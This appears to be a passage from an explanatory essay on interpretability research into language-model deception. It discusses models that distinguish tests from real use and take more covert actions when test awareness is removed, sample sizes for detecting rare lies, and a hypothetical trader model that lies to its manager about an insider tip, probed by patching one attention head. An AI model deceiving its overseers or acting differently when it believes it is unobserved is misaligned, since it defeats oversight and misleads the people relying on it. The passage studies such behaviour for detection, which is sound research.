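The last claim doesn't require the model to have developed the strategy itself. A company that wants to prevent harm may care only whether users end up with false beliefs. But the claim does require evidence about real use, and tests may be a poor substitute. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* summarises an experiment that found a larger effect in other models. When researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning,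 the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent.

Measuring rare deception also requires very large samples. Suppose a company replaces the head and finds no deception in 30,000 independent conversations. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the sample would contain no deception about 5 per cent of the time, because (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The company could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, but not that it was zero. This assumes that the company would recognise every deceptive answer.

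### One hypothetical head

Suppose a model plays the automated trader and usually denies having received a tip. On 200 prompts, "No" scores an average of 2.0 higher than "Yes". A researcher replaces the output of one head, H, with its average over runs that ended in honest answers, and the difference falls to 0.5. This result is enough to support the weakest claim, that patching H lowers the score of the false answer relative to the true one on these prompts.

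A patch that reduces the logit difference between "No", the lie, and "Yes" from 2.0 to 0.5 doesn't show that the model would have been honest. If those are the only two options, the patch lowers the probability of "No" from 88 to 62 per cent, so the model would still lie more often than not. Whether it would have told any particular lie depends on the random number drawn in that run.

Next, the researcher replaces H's output with its average over deceptive answers to other, similar prompts. The difference falls only to 1.8, so nearly all of the original effect depended on using honest runs. The researcher then samples complete answers. The share that mislead the manager falls from 80 to 65 per cent with the patch, but only to 78 per cent when the researcher patches random heads by a similar amount. H therefore affects how often the model deceives in this scenario.

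H might still just promote the word "No". To check, the researcher asks whether the trader relied only on public information, which makes "Yes" the false answer. The patch now lowers the score of "Yes" by 1.3, so H doesn't promote one particular word. It doesn't promote false answers in general either, because the patch changes almost nothing on prompts where the trader never received a tip and the false answer would be a confession. The patch also has about the same effect when the prompt no longer tells the trader to maximise returns, which makes that instruction an unlikely explanation.

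The patch's effect hardly depends on whether the false answer can mislead anyone. It lowers that answer's score by 1.5 when the manager doesn't know about the tip, and by 1.4 when the prompt states that the manager already knows. H has so far seemed to help the model mislead its manager, but it might instead suppress any mention of confidential information, which the model could have learned to do from examples about protecting private data. The researcher could test this with prompts in which the model holds a harmless secret and nobody gains from a false answer.

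If H has the same effect there, "H causes deception" is a poor description of what it does, even though patching it makes the trader more honest. A company could still use the patch to reduce false denials in this scenario. Before using it in a product, the company would need to test it on real conversations, including ones where the model is right to keep information private.
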